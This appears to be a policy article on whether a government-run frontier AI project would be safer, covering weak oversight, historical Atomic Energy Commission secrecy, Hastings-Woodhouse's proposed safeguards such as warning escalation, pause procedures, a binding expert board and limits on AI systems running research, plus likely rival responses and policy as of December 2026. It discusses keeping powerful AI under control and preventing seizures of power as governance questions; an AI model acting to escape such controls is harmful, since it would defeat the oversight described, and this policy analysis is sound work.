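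Supporters of a state project can reply that a company's chief executive does not answer to voters, inspectors general or legislators. This is a good argument where those checks work, but Trump has dismissed many inspectors general and left the nuclear weapons safety board with a single member.

On paper, the AEC had stronger overseers. The 1946 law required the commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", and the committee's members had access to secrets. Over time the committee became one of the nuclear industry's most loyal supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Secrecy also kept major decisions within a small circle. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work to go ahead in January 1950, after a debate the public had barely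 heard about.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is a good idea, but asks what would make one safer. She interviewed experts and proposed seven features:

- rules for passing warnings up to the leadership
- procedures for pausing the work
- a board of technical experts with binding authority
- separate teams for auditing and for estimating risk
- a division to follow rival states and prepare for crises, including theft of the weights and attempts to seize power from inside
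- a programme to develop ways of checking compliance with international agreements
- limits on how far AI systems may run the research themselves

Her plan for warnings is the most detailed. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. They would also report whenever a model showed a listed ability and each time effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more chips) grew by a set factor. Company frameworks have used factors of two at OpenAI, four at Anthropic and six at Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, these factors would trigger reports about every four, seven and nine months, respectively. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause.

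Her model for emergencies is CRITIC, a system the government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

The board matters most for preventing a seizure of power. Congress would give it legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what they may do. But if a president could dismiss its members or leave their seats empty, the board would be weakest against a president trying to seize power. Congress could require a quorum before any training run starts, so that a president could not avoid the board's review by leaving seats empty.

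### How rivals would respond

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because it assumes rivals would let the United States gain lasting dominance. They expected China to respond with spying and cyberattacks, and perhaps strikes on data centres. A project of that size would also be hard to hide.

The Soviet reaction to the atomic bomb fits this warning. Stalin's government already had a small bomb project, but within two weeks of Hiroshima it created a special committee with enormous resources. However, the Soviets were responding to the weapon, not to state ownership of it. China would have similar reasons to fear a private American company about to build a decisive AI system.

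State ownership would still make the threat look more deliberate, and an open call to race would strengthen that impression. But a government that ran the only American project could offer to slow it down in return for limits on China's, which it can't easily do with five competing companies. It would have much less room to make that offer if the project's purpose were to win a race as fast as possible. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to prepare for diplomacy and remain able to stop, but on the grounds that researchers may not learn in time how to keep such powerful systems under control.

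### Where policy stands in December 2026

No American or allied government has taken over a frontier laboratory. Trump's June order set up voluntary reviews of new models, and in it the White House rejected "overly burdensome regulation". NSPM-11 offers companies help with security and tightens the terms on which they sell to the military. On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

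The Genesis Mission, a national platform for using AI in science, is the closest thing to a state AI project that Washington has begun. It accompanies new computing clusters that the Energy Department is building with Nvidia and HPE, according to Converge Digest's *The Genesis Mission*. The government has also taken stakes in the chip and computer makers Intel and IBM, but not in a frontier laboratory. Stan reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for taking a stake in one.

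American allies have mostly put public money into private or shared projects. France's public investment bank has bought a stake in Mistral. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing sites, and Britain set up a unit with up to £500 million to support domestic AI companies.

The more ambitious plans are all still proposals. Congress has not created the programme its commission recommended in 2024, and neither Sanders's plan nor Altman's has become law.
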